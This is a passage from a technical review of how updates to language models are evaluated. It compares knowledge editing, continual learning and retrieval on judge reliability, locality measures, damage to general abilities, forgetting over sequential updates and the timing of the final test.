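A strong model can judge short factual answers without most of these errors, but a weak one introduces errors of its own. On the 200 examples checked by hand, a judge built on Mistral-7B matched the human raters in 63% to 76% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 88% to 92% for string containment. The larger Qwen2.5-32B matched them in 90% to 96%. In *SAKE* (2025), a benchmark for editing models that process sound, GPT-5 mini matched human judgments on 98.6% of 210 correctness decisions.

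Studies also give their judges different instructions. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), the judge must score answers from 0 to 5 and choose the lower score when in doubt. A response that gives the new fact and then retracts it gets 0. A response that completes the first step of a two-step question and then goes off topic gets 3. A judge limited to "correct" and "incorrect" would give both responses the same mark.

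In its own experiments, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* let models write up to 50 tokens, or 1,024 for the reasoning model, and used Qwen2.5-72B to judge the answers. After a long sequence of edits to Llama-3.1-8B on zsRE, AlphaEdit's update accuracy was 69.5%, while SCR, which searches a store of single-sentence facts, scored 84.4%. On WikiData-counterfact, AlphaEdit scored 30.5% and SCR 88.2%. These scores also reflect damage from accumulated edits, but SCR led after single edits too. With the reasoning model and 100 zsRE facts, ROME scored 36%, AlphaEdit 43% and SCR 85%.

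Free generation with a judge probably favours retrieval and other prompt-based methods, because they don't damage the model's ability to write a sensible answer and stop. This isn't necessarily unfair, since users want such answers. The marking rule may also explain why two papers by overlapping teams report such different results for GRACE on the same dataset and model, although other settings may have differed too. GRACE's update accuracy was 95.4% in He, Song and Sun's earlier tests of SCR and 40.9% in the later paper, while SCR's score was only 4 points lower. GRACE also lost the most when Yang and colleagues changed the marking.

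### How far judges agree with clinicians

String matching can't score MedKIT's open comparisons and treatment recommendations, so Thede and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. They validated it more thoroughly than most editing studies do. Two clinicians independently scored 100 responses from 1 to 5, and seven models scored the same responses using the same guide. The next table uses Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the responses in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

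| Agreement | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two clinicians | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' average | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Range of the seven judges, with the clinicians' average | 0.59 to 0.86 | 0.42 to 0.64 |

GPT-4o seems to agree with the clinicians better than they agree with each other, but the comparison is uneven, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors. If the clinicians correlate at r, a third clinician of the same quality should correlate with their average at about

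r / √((1 + r)/2).

This gives 0.81 for comparisons and 0.69 for recommendations. GPT-4o is therefore about as good as another clinician on comparisons and slightly worse on recommendations. It was weaker still at identifying the preferred treatment, if any, in a recommendation. Its answer matched a clinician's 51% of the time, while the clinicians' answers matched each other 62% of the time.

The judges' largest errors came where the clinicians disagreed. GPT-4o was off by 0.31 points on average when both clinicians gave a comparison the same score, and by 1.82 when their scores differed. Some of these responses may have no single correct score, and a better judge wouldn't solve that.

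Thede and colleagues also tested whether their conclusions about methods depended on the choice of judge. On open comparisons, all seven judges sorted the methods into the same three groups, with the oracle conditions at the top, AlphaEdit at the bottom and everything else in between. On recommendations, five of the seven separated the oracle conditions from the rest in the same way. GPT-4o was one of the two that differed, and the methods it grouped differently had nearly equal scores. The judges' scores can therefore support a claim that one method is far better than another, but not a ranking within the middle group, where the differences are too small.

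All 100 responses in the validation came from Qwen-3-4B, with or without evidence in its prompt, and none came from a model with altered weights. The validation therefore provides little evidence of how judges treat the endless repetition and retracted answers that edited models can produce.

The scoring guide for recommendations also makes change hard to detect. A response that mentions neither of the two treatments counts as neutral and gets 3 out of 5 (0.5 after rescaling), close to the models' average before any update. A fine-tuned model that recommends a third treatment would score about the same, whether or not it had learned the trial's result.

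### Asking the question differently

A strict judge can still overrate an update if the test asks only the question used to make it. In the negation tests from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues varied both the statement used for the edit and the question. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine parameter-editing methods and counted how often the model answered with exactly the inserted word. For AlphaEdit on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, the results were as follows, in per cent:

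| Statement used for the edit | Asked "… is" | Asked "… is not" |
|---|---|---|
| "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" | 83.0 | 96.0 |

Telling the model that Darrieux's mother language is not English therefore usually made it answer "English" when asked what the language is. The edit seems to have linked the name to the word largely regardless of the statement that joined them. The design of these methods makes this likely, because they change a layer's output at the last token of the subject's name, which the model processes before it reaches "is" or "is not". The stored value is therefore the same for both wordings, and only later processing can distinguish them.

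Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. AlphaEdit's score on CounterFact fell from 95.6% to 76.5% with Llama-3 and from 86.0% to 31.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Both search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and that change need not work through meaning. On this view, editing methods take shortcuts that tests without negative examples have hidden.

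The evidence is less uniform than this argument suggests. On Wiki-Counterfact, one of their four datasets, AlphaEdit with Llama-3 gave the inserted word in only 4.2% of answers to negated questions when scored by exact match. Yet probability comparison showed that the same edits made the new word more probable than the old one in 78.2% of cases. The edits wrongly favored the new word here too, but the model usually answered with some other word. Both measures are accurate, but the problem looks almost absent under exact match and severe under probability comparison.

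The results also lack a control. Language models may handle "is not" badly even for facts they learned in ordinary training, and the study doesn't report how the unedited models answer negated questions about such facts, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from editing. The tests do show that a high score on the original question is weak evidence that a model has learned the statement, because an edited model may give the same answer to the negated question. For example, it may name Tom Berg both when asked who runs Acme and when asked who doesn't.

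## What the model should keep from before the update

A method that teaches a model about Tom Berg may also damage what the model knew about other things, or even its ability to follow instructions. Papers on knowledge editing usually look for this damage in neighbouring facts, such as who heads other organisations, while papers on continual learning run general benchmarks of reasoning, coding or exam questions. Papers on retrieval often test neither, because retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. Since the tests differ, a small loss reported for one type of method is poor evidence of how it compares with the others.

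### Which nearby answers should change

CounterFact tests locality with neighbours, which are other subjects that share the old answer. Suppose Ana Ruiz also heads a charity. After the Acme update, the model should still name her as the charity's head. An edit that also changed this answer to "Berg" would fail the test.

For other nearby questions, the right answer does change. The table gives some invented examples.

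| Question | Right answer before 3 March | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|
| What does Acme make? | Pumps | Pumps |
| Who heads the charity? | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |
| Does Ana Ruiz run Acme? | Yes | No |
| Where did Acme's chief executive study? | Ruiz's university | Berg's university |
| Who was Acme's previous chief executive? | Ruiz's predecessor | Ana Ruiz |
| Who ran Acme in 2020? | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |

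A test that rewards unchanged answers on all six questions would count three correct answers as damage and give full marks to a model that had learned nothing. The last question carries the opposite risk, because it looks like a question about the update but the old answer is still right. ROME is likely to get it wrong because its edit takes effect at the name "Acme", before the model processes "in 2020".

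Benchmark builders can safely require a model's answers to stay the same only on questions the update doesn't affect. For all other questions, they have to work out which answer is correct given the update.

### Faults in the usual locality tests

The usual tests measure change badly, even on unrelated questions. Most papers either compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer or check that the neighbour's true answer is still more probable than the newly inserted one. In January 2026, Wei Liu and colleagues identified three faults in these tests in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*

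- The base model may never have known the reference answer, so a wrong answer after the edit may have nothing to do with the edit.
- Exact match fails a model that writes "MIT" when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
- Later words of an answer, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts", can be easy to guess whatever the question was.

To see how common these problems are, they tested the unedited Llama-3-8B on 2,000 locality questions each from zsRE and CounterFact. GPT-5-nano judged whether the model's own answer agreed with the reference. The "looser measure" in the table is token accuracy under teacher forcing for zsRE and probability comparison for CounterFact.

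| Questions | Share of the dataset | Exact match | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model knew the answer | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| zsRE, model did not | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, model knew the answer | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CounterFact, model did not | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% |

On zsRE, token accuracy differs by only 3 points between questions the model could answer and questions it couldn't, so it can't show whether an edit destroyed knowledge the model had.

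### Comparing the model with itself

Wei Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answer and comparing the model's behaviour before and after the edit. They take the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token at the end of a question, which is where its answer begins. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t)),

where p(t) is the probability of token t before the edit and p′(t) its probability afterwards. D is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit. The other measure, top-k overlap, is easier to interpret. It is the share of the k most probable tokens that are still among the top k after the edit. If three of the five likeliest first tokens after "What does Acme make?" survive the update, the top-5 overlap is 60%.

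They then tested whether each measure responds to known differences in protection. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. They varied it from a hundredth of its usual value to a hundred times it, and made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 at each value. The unwanted change inside the edited layers grew more than a thousandfold from the strongest protection to the weakest. Probability comparison fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

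The choice of measure also reverses rankings. These are results for three of the ten methods they compared, after 2,000 zsRE edits to the same model:

| Measure of locality | No edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AdaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy, teacher forcing | 38.6% | 43.3% | 45.3% | 48.0% |
| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 46.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% |

Of the three edited models, AdaEdit, a variant of MEMIT, preserves other knowledge best by token accuracy but worst by top-1 overlap. All three score higher than the original model on token accuracy. The new measures also ranked the ten methods more consistently across the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the old ones.

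This is convincing evidence against the old measures, but the new ones may overstate the damage to knowledge. The unedited model's answers matched the zsRE references exactly in 0.2% of cases, compared with 5.1% after MEMIT and 10.0% after AdaEdit. The edits probably trained the models to reply with a bare name, as the dataset does, instead of a full sentence. That changes the first token even when the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Wei Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring at the end of the question doesn't capture everything about a longer answer.

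Their proposed measure also has to be read alongside update accuracy, because a method that does nothing scores 100%. On CounterFact, WISE had a top-1 overlap of 97.7%, by far the best of the ten methods, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded.

### Why general benchmarks are needed too

Testing neighbouring facts can't show whether a model has become worse at arithmetic or at following a requested format. Continual learning papers test such abilities, but often only a few. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models. Nine tested factual knowledge, and none tested whether a model could still use software tools or cite its sources.

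CapTrack sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. Competence covers what a model can do when asked in the best way, such as recalling facts and solving problems. Default behaviour covers what it tends to do without being told to, including how often it refuses and how long its answers are. Execution covers how reliably it follows instructions, such as keeping to a format. CapTrack reports each result as a percentage change from the original model.

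A single benchmark can be misleading. For example, after training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

### Damage in MedKIT

MedKIT measures damage both to knowledge that should stay the same and to general abilities. Each update has a locality question about a treatment comparison in the same group of cancers but for a different condition and setting, so the right answer should not change. GPT-4o marks the response, and the result is the change from the base model's score. Subtracting the base score avoids counting facts the model never knew as damage, but the measure can still miss a change from one wrong answer to another. To test general abilities, Thede and colleagues used CapTrack without its long-context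 tasks.

The table averages their results by family. Locality is a change in percentage points, so negative numbers mean damage. The other columns give the percentage lost, so larger numbers are worse.

| Family | Locality | Competence lost | Default behaviour lost | Execution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter editing (AlphaEdit, MEMIT) | −32.6 | 57.1 | 39.4 | 60.9 |
| Memory-based editing (GRACE, MEMOIR, WISE) | +0.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
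| In-context editing (IKE) | +1.2 | Set to 0 | Set to 0 | Set to 0 |
| Continual learning (LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA, SEEKR) | −5.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Retrieval (BM25, dense search; also agentic search for general abilities) | −0.3 | Set to 0 | Set to 0 | Set to 0 |

Parameter editing did by far the most harm. AlphaEdit, whose null-space step is meant to protect other knowledge, was the worst method on every measure and lost 78.7% of competence. MEMIT's effect varied widely by model. Locality fell by 3.8 points on Qwen-3-4B and by 56.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

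The average change in locality for continual learning doesn't reflect the result on any single model. The three methods lost between 21 and 31 points of locality on Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, but changed it by only −1.4 to +0.7 points on the other four models. Fine-tuning therefore left neighbouring facts almost intact on most models. Something about Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, or about how training worked on it, made it lose far more.

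Differences of a few per cent in general ability are hard to interpret, because Thede and colleagues counted only losses. When a model improved on a test, they recorded a change of zero. Suppose an update has no real effect, but random variation moves each score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The average recorded loss is then

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

If σ is 5%, a harmless method appears to lose 2%. The three memory-based methods ran on a smaller sample of CapTrack, so their scores are noisier and their apparent losses are probably inflated more. GRACE's 3.6% loss of competence may therefore be partly or even mostly noise.

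### Retrieval's assumed zero

The results for IKE and the retrieval methods have no such noise, because Thede and colleagues didn't measure how these methods affect general abilities. The paper describes the scores as "0 by construction" on the grounds that the methods don't alter the model. The weights do stay the same, but a user receives answers from the whole system, which may put three research abstracts and a new instruction before the question.

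Thede and colleagues ran the locality test with retrieval on and found almost no change. This is only weak reassurance, because the retrieved text may not always have reached the model.

Other studies have measured losses. Abonizio and colleagues found that putting news articles before every question lowered scores on general tests. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of medical question answering, included six medical subjects from MMLU, the exam MMLU-Pro is based on. Retrieval frequently lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, close to the size of those in MedKIT. With retrieval, models with 70 billion or more scored within 1 or 2 points of what they scored without it.

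In *MuninAI* (2026), plain retrieval did worse than no retrieval with all three base models. When the search missed the relevant document, Qwen models tended to conclude that the information was unavailable, even though they could sometimes answer the same question from memory. Another model ended its turn without answering on 162 of 199 questions.

### Dated questions in *RAG or Learning?*

*RAG or Learning?* (Hanbing Liu and colleagues, July 2026) provides the clearest evidence that retrieval can damage old knowledge. Its dataset contains 513 facts from Wikipedia, dated between 1 January 2024 and 31 October 2025. They concern subjects that change often, in ten areas including company leadership, sport and economic policy. Each fact is a triple with a date added, for example (World's Richest Person, held by, Jeff Bezos, 5 March 2024).

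A language model drafted questions from these facts, and people checked them. The commonsense questions come from an existing benchmark, TruthfulQA. There are five types:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: the answer dates from before 2024 | 111 | Who was the richest person in the world in March 2014? |
| Single date | 513 | Who was the richest on 20 August 2025? |
| Several dates | 218 | Who held the position at any point in 2024? |
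| Several sources | 59 | Which company's share surge cost Elon Musk the position on 10 September 2025? |
| Commonsense, multiple choice | 817 | What is the brightest star in the night sky? |

The historical questions resemble "Who ran Acme in 2020?", which few other benchmarks ask. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly.

The three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B, all have training data that ends before 2024. The editing methods and LoRA ran only on LLaMA-3.1, so only that model allows a comparison of all the families. Plain retrieval put the four most similar facts in the prompt. A second version, ReAct, used agentic search with up to three steps. Liu and colleagues also built their own retrieval method, Chronos. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1, in per cent:

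| Method | Historical | Single date | Several dates | Several sources | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.95 | 11.31 | 1.38 | 1.69 | 45.53 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 44.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 42.59 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 46.51 |
| LoRA | 35.14 | 71.15 | 4.13 | 10.17 | 40.27 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 | 39.91 | 16.95 | 45.41 |
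| ReAct retrieval | 6.31 | 64.52 | 47.25 | 32.20 | 47.98 |
| Chronos | 50.45 | 92.40 | 63.76 | 61.02 | 50.55 |

Plain retrieval raised accuracy on single-date questions by 69 points but lowered accuracy on historical questions by 35. LoRA raised the former by 60 points and lowered the latter by 11. The drop on historical questions was therefore more than three times as large with retrieval as with LoRA, even though only LoRA changes the model's weights. Plain retrieval also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 51 points and Claude's by 29.

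A general benchmark alone can miss the harm that editing does. After ROME's edits, the model answered only 12 of the 111 historical questions correctly, down from 51, but it lost only 5 correct answers out of 817 on the commonsense questions. WISE did almost no harm on any of the five types, but it learned almost nothing. When asked who the richest person was on five different dates in 2024, it answered "Elon Musk" each time.

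### Why retrieval lost the historical answers

The prompt and the collection together explain most of retrieval's loss. The collection held only facts from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt required the model to answer "using ONLY the retrieved factual statements". When a user asks who was richest in 2014, the search returns people who were richest a decade later. A model that follows the instruction can't answer "Bill Gates", even if it learned that answer in training. In the test without retrieval, the prompt instructed the model to use its own knowledge.

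The same would happen with Acme if the collection held only this year's news. If a user asked who ran the company in 2020, the system would find the press release about Berg and either name him or give no answer.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a small test of this explanation on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects. When allowed to use its own knowledge and given no context, the model answered 83.7% correctly. When Fasolino told it to answer only from the context and supplied three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

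The commonsense questions in *RAG or Learning?* hid this effect. The model scored almost the same on them with plain retrieval as without it, probably because they are multiple choice. A model can pick from listed answers even when the retrieved facts are useless.

The 35-point loss is avoidable. The company could keep old articles in the collection or, as SCR does, let the model fall back on its weights when the search finds nothing relevant. One could therefore call the loss a design mistake rather than a drawback of retrieval, but developers often restrict a model to the retrieved text on purpose, to stop it from making things up, so the loss can occur in real systems. The 35-point loss and the zero in MedKIT each apply to one configuration.

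### How Chronos avoids the loss

Chronos first asks the language model to extract the names and the time period from a question. It then scores each stored fact by

0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−Δ/180),

where Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in the question, or zero if the date falls within the period. For a question about who runs Acme in April, the press release of 3 March is 29 days outside the period, so the second term adds 0.21. For a profile of Ruiz from 1 April of the previous year, it adds only 0.03. The press release therefore ranks higher unless the profile is considerably more similar to the question.

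Next, Chronos puts the facts in date order and prompts the model to add relevant events, from its own memory, for the period in the question. The model can then add a missing link or search again. For the question about Musk, it added that Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which connects Ellison's rise to Oracle's share price. Finally, Chronos writes the result out as a general timeline and as a separate history for each name, and the model answers from that text.

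With LLaMA-3.1, Chronos answered 56 of the 111 historical questions correctly, compared with 51 for the model alone. That gap is too small to show an improvement, but historical accuracy no longer drops. To find out which step was responsible, Hanbing Liu and colleagues removed the steps one at a time with GPT-4o. Removing the events recalled by the model cut historical accuracy from 63.96% to 6.31%, while single-date accuracy rose slightly, from 96.30% to 97.66%. Removing any other step had a much smaller effect on historical accuracy.

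This result strongly supports the explanation based on the prompt. Chronos's final prompt also forbids outside knowledge, so the model can use what it remembers only if an earlier step has written it into the evidence. Removing that restriction from plain retrieval would be a simpler remedy, but Hanbing Liu and colleagues didn't test it. Without that test, Chronos's advantage on historical questions shows that letting the model use its memory helps, but not necessarily that timelines do.

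### How much the small question sets can show

Some of the differences in *RAG or Learning?* rest on very few questions. On several-source questions, plain retrieval scored 16.95% and LoRA 10.17%, which means 10 and 6 correct answers out of 59. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the gap is roughly

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

This gives 6.3 points, so the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. The 6.8-point gap is compatible with anything from a LoRA lead of about 5 points to a retrieval lead of about 19.

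These results can't show whether retrieval or LoRA is better at combining sources, even though testing both on the same questions can make a comparison more precise. In the case most favourable to retrieval, it correctly answered all six questions that LoRA got right, plus four that LoRA got wrong. If the methods were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same method one time in eight.

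The historical results are more certain. By the same formula, plain retrieval lost 35 points and scored 24 points below LoRA, each give or take 11. LoRA lost 11 points, give or take 13, so its true loss might be zero. The answers to individual questions could show whether this loss is real. If LoRA had lost 12 correct answers and gained none, the loss would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Hanbing Liu and colleagues also calculate an overall score for each method as the unweighted average of the five columns. One several-source question therefore counts as much as 14 commonsense questions, and the overall score does not show how much a method lost on historical questions.

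### Testing the whole system

Researchers should therefore measure damage on the whole system by giving the same set of old questions to the base model alone and then to the finished system, with its retriever, added memory and instructions all running. For MedKIT, this would mean running CapTrack with retrieved abstracts in the prompt. Accuracy is a better measure here than top-k overlap, because a new prompt can change how an answer begins without making it wrong.

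The decision about when to search is part of a retrieval system, so putting text about cancer research in front of an arithmetic problem may be a fair test, even though a sensible system wouldn't search in that case. ReAct's prompt lets the model answer commonsense questions without searching, and ReAct scored 48% on them, slightly above the model without retrieval. The prompt has no such exception for questions about the past, on which ReAct scored 6%.

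The *RAG or Learning?* results give a rough idea of how accurately a system would have to decide when to search. A system could add retrieved text to a share s of historical questions and answer the rest from its weights. If the two groups are equally difficult, LLaMA-3.1 with plain retrieval would lose about 35s points. That is less than LoRA's 11-point loss only if s is below about 31%. This may be hard to achieve, because a historical question such as "Who ran Acme in 2020?" looks very much like one that needs the latest news.

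## How many updates, in what order, and when to test

Acme's change of chief executive is one of many updates a model needs over a year, and each later update can damage earlier ones. In an April test, the model's answer may be Tom Berg, but in the same test in December it may be Ana Ruiz again. The number of updates and the time of testing can therefore determine which method looks best.

### Single, batch and sequential updates

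Suppose a benchmark has 300 new facts. In a single-update test, researchers change one fact, test the model, and restore the original model before moving to the next. In a batch test, they make all 300 changes at once. In a sequential test, they make the changes one after another, or in groups, and never restore the original model. Each update after the first then starts from a model that earlier updates have altered, as happens to a model in use.

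Whether edits are made in a batch or in sequence makes a large difference for MEMIT. In the zsRE tests described earlier, it scored about the same whether it stored one fact or 2,048 at once. In WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues applied updates in sequence, and MEMIT's accuracy fell close to zero within about 250 updates. The models and scoring also differed, but MEMIT's method is a reason to expect a collapse. It fits all the new pairs in a batch together, but in a sequence it fits each new pair to weights that earlier edits have changed. Its calculation protects a sample of ordinary text but not the earlier edits.

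Facts can also be added in large batches, so the same number of facts can involve very different numbers of updates. In WikiBigEdit, LoRA was trained on each of the eight time steps as a whole, while the editing methods made thousands of updates within the first step alone. LoRA training could return to a fact while covering others, which probably helped it.

The order of the updates also matters. If Acme's change is the last of the 300, no later update can damage it. A fair test gives every method the facts in the same order and scores both early and late facts.

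### Backward transfer

Research on continual learning has a standard measure of what later training does to earlier knowledge. It goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who worked on image recognition. Let R(i, k) be the accuracy on the facts of stage k when researchers test the model after stage i, and let K be the number of stages. Backward transfer is

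BWT = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1.

For each stage except the last, the formula takes the accuracy at the very end and subtracts the accuracy just after the model learned that stage. A negative result means forgetting. In this invented example, a model receives updates in March, April and May:

| Tested after | March's facts | April's facts | May's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
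| March update | 90% | – | – |
| April update | 60% | 80% | – |
| May update | 75% | 70% | 85% |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on March's facts and from 80% to 70% on April's, so backward transfer is ((75 − 90) + (70 − 80)) / 2 = −12.5 points.

The formula uses only the last row and the diagonal, so it leaves out the dip to 60% in April. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) uses a version that averages over every later test. On the same numbers, it gives ((60 − 90) + (75 − 90) + (70 − 80)) / 3 = −18.3 points. Papers that report "backward transfer" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

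A method that never learns anything has nothing to forget, so it scores zero on both versions, which looks perfect. Backward transfer is informative only when reported with the accuracy measured just after each update.

### WikiBigEdit: the winner depends on the length

WikiBigEdit has half a million facts, enough for the ranking to change several times. The table shows what a researcher would conclude by stopping at different points. The editing results come from Llama-2-7B.

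| Updates so far | Result at that point |
|---|---|
| About 250 | ROME and MEMIT have fallen close to zero |
| Fewer than 500 | WISE is about level with retrieval |
| 10,000 | WISE is no better than the model before any update |
| Fewer than about 100,000 | Plain LoRA is ahead of merged LoRA |
| More than about 100,000 | Merged LoRA is ahead of plain LoRA |

On a benchmark of 400 facts, WISE would therefore have looked competitive with retrieval. Most editing benchmarks are closer to that size than to WikiBigEdit's.

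Plain LoRA kept declining after merged LoRA overtook it, and ended at or below the accuracy of the base model. The merged version probably stayed accurate for longer because merging kept only a quarter of each step's change to the weights, so the model learned the newest facts less thoroughly but overwrote less of what it had learned before. When Thede and colleagues merged in equal proportions, the model did better at first but lost more later, so the best setting also depends on how long the sequence will be. When they kept only a quarter of each change, they saw signs of positive backward transfer, where training on new facts improved answers about older ones.

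Retrieval stayed almost perfect on the original update questions, but on rephrased and persona questions its accuracy on older facts fell with each large batch of new ones. The older facts were still stored, but the store had filled with similar questions, and only two of them went into the prompt. "Who's in charge at Acme?" might have had one close match in February and dozens by July, most of them about other companies.

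### MedKIT: gains that fade and gains that were small

MedKIT has only 283 test updates, but Thede and colleagues checked retention for every method. After each weekly batch, they added two updates to a pool of earlier ones, which grew to about 96 updates over 48 batches. They tested the model on this pool after every second batch.

The table gives average gains over the base model's accuracy, computed from the paper's results for each of the five models. The last column subtracts the gain on the newest updates from the gain on earlier ones, so a negative number means forgetting.

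| Method | Newest updates (pp) | Earlier updates (pp) | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKR | +51.0 | +30.3 | −20.6 |
| O-LoRA | +49.1 | +20.9 | −28.2 |
| LoRA-Merge | +38.7 | +15.6 | −23.2 |
| MEMOIR | +46.8 | +16.7 | −30.1 |
| GRACE | +10.9 | +13.3 | +2.4 |
| WISE | +8.4 | −0.4 | −8.8 |
| IKE | +19.3 | +2.0 | −17.3 |
| MEMIT | +11.4 | −3.3 | −14.7 |
| AlphaEdit | −14.5 | −18.7 | −4.3 |
| BM25 | +4.2 | +1.6 | −2.6 |
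| Dense search | −0.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 |

MEMOIR's performance dropped the most between the newest updates and earlier ones, with its lead over GRACE falling from 36 points to 3. Its masks are meant to keep edits separate, but prompts with similar meanings get similar masks, and MedKIT's questions all follow the same few templates. Many edits may therefore have changed the same columns of its memory.

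GRACE was stable, but its gain was only 10.9 points, compared with 46 on MedKIT's update question. The retention test probably pools all the questions with fixed answers, which would explain the difference. For each fact, these are one update question, two paraphrases and one reversed question. GRACE's gains on these four average (46.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 4 = 11.9 points, close to the figure in the table. GRACE seems to have retained its edits well for their exact wording, but they barely improved its answers to the other questions.

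Replay helped SEEKR keep earlier updates. It retained 9 points more on them than O-LoRA and did about as well on the newest ones, but it still lost 21 points. Thede and colleagues say this is because the facts are largely independent, so replaying one doesn't help the model keep another. That can't be the whole explanation, because SEEKR could store up to 200 examples, enough to cover most of the 283 updates.

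Retrieval's gains were small and changed little over time. BM25 and dense search each averaged +1.6 points on earlier updates, but retrieval probably did not produce even this gain. The two methods scored almost the same on every model, for example +4.4 and +4.3 on Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and −0.2 and 0.0 on MedGemma-4B. Methods that find different abstracts are unlikely to match so closely. The pool of earlier updates was probably slightly easier for some models than the questions used for the baseline, which could also explain GRACE's apparent improvement.

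Stability at such a low level is therefore weak evidence for retrieval. IKE also leaves the weights alone, yet its gain fell from 19 points to 2. Thede and colleagues don't explain this drop, but it suggests that storing facts outside the weights doesn't guarantee that the model will keep using them.

### *Beyond Endpoint Scores*: a badly timed final test

In WikiBigEdit, the ranking changed as the sequence grew longer. In *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, Choi (2026) found a case where the ranking changed from one month to the next and then changed back. The benchmark in that paper has 4,739 changed facts from Wikidata, in 24 monthly steps from January 2024 to December 2025. After each step, Choi tested the model on the facts from all months so far, checking whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than wrong answers of the same kind.

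The comparison is between two training schemes that both use LoRA and both replay old facts:

- Cumulative replay trains one adapter every month on all the facts so far. Choi first used rank 8, a conventional choice.
- The periodic hierarchy has a fast adapter of rank 8 for monthly updates and a slow adapter of rank 64. Every six months it replays the whole history, a step that Choi calls consolidation.

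Under the hierarchy, the model would learn of Berg's appointment in March and might partly forget it as the fast adapter trained on April's and May's facts. In June, consolidation would go over it again along with everything else. Accuracy therefore rises and falls regularly. On Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 97.3% in the consolidation months and 86.8% midway between them.

The hierarchy led replay by 13.1 points when tested in month 24, which is a consolidation month. Its average lead over all 24 months was 4.0 points, so the final test overstated its advantage more than threefold. A test in month 23 would have favored replay, which was then ahead by 4.9 points.

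Final-month scores also hide differences between versions of the hierarchy. Choi ran it with consolidation every 3, 6 or 12 months. All three intervals divide evenly into 24 months, so each version had just consolidated at the end and scored about 96.9%. Their average scores over the whole period were 94.3%, 88.5% and 81.3%.

### How the adapter's rank changes the winner

Choi first concluded that the hierarchy needed less compute and retained facts better. But the hierarchy's two adapters have a combined rank of 72, while the replay adapter has a rank of 8 and may be too small to store thousands of facts. Choi therefore repeated the comparison with larger replay adapters and left the hierarchy unchanged. Positive numbers in the table mean the hierarchy did better.

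| Rank of the replay adapter | Margin in month 24 (pp) | Average margin (pp) | Months in which the hierarchy led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +13.1 | +4.0 | 15 of 24 |
| 16 | +6.9 | −2.5 | 10 of 24 |
| 32 | +1.6 | −6.7 | 6 of 24 |
| 64 | −0.6 | −9.1 | 4 of 24 |
| 72 | −0.4 | −9.3 | 1 of 24 |

Replay was better on average from rank 16 upwards. In the final test, in month 24, the hierarchy was still ahead at ranks 16 and 32, and the two methods appeared tied at ranks 64 and 72, where replay led by 9 points on average. At every rank, the final test overstated the hierarchy's performance relative to replay by 8 to 9 points. Rank and timing therefore had nearly independent effects, and a study that got only one of them right could still have reached the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

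The reversal also appeared on paraphrased questions and on a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the hierarchy beat rank-8 replay by an average of 5.0 points but trailed rank-72 replay by 11.6. On Llama, raising the rank reduced replay's accuracy on unchanged facts from 73.9% to 68.2%, though the hierarchy scored even lower, at 64.6%. The hierarchy's remaining advantage was that it took less than a third of the training time.

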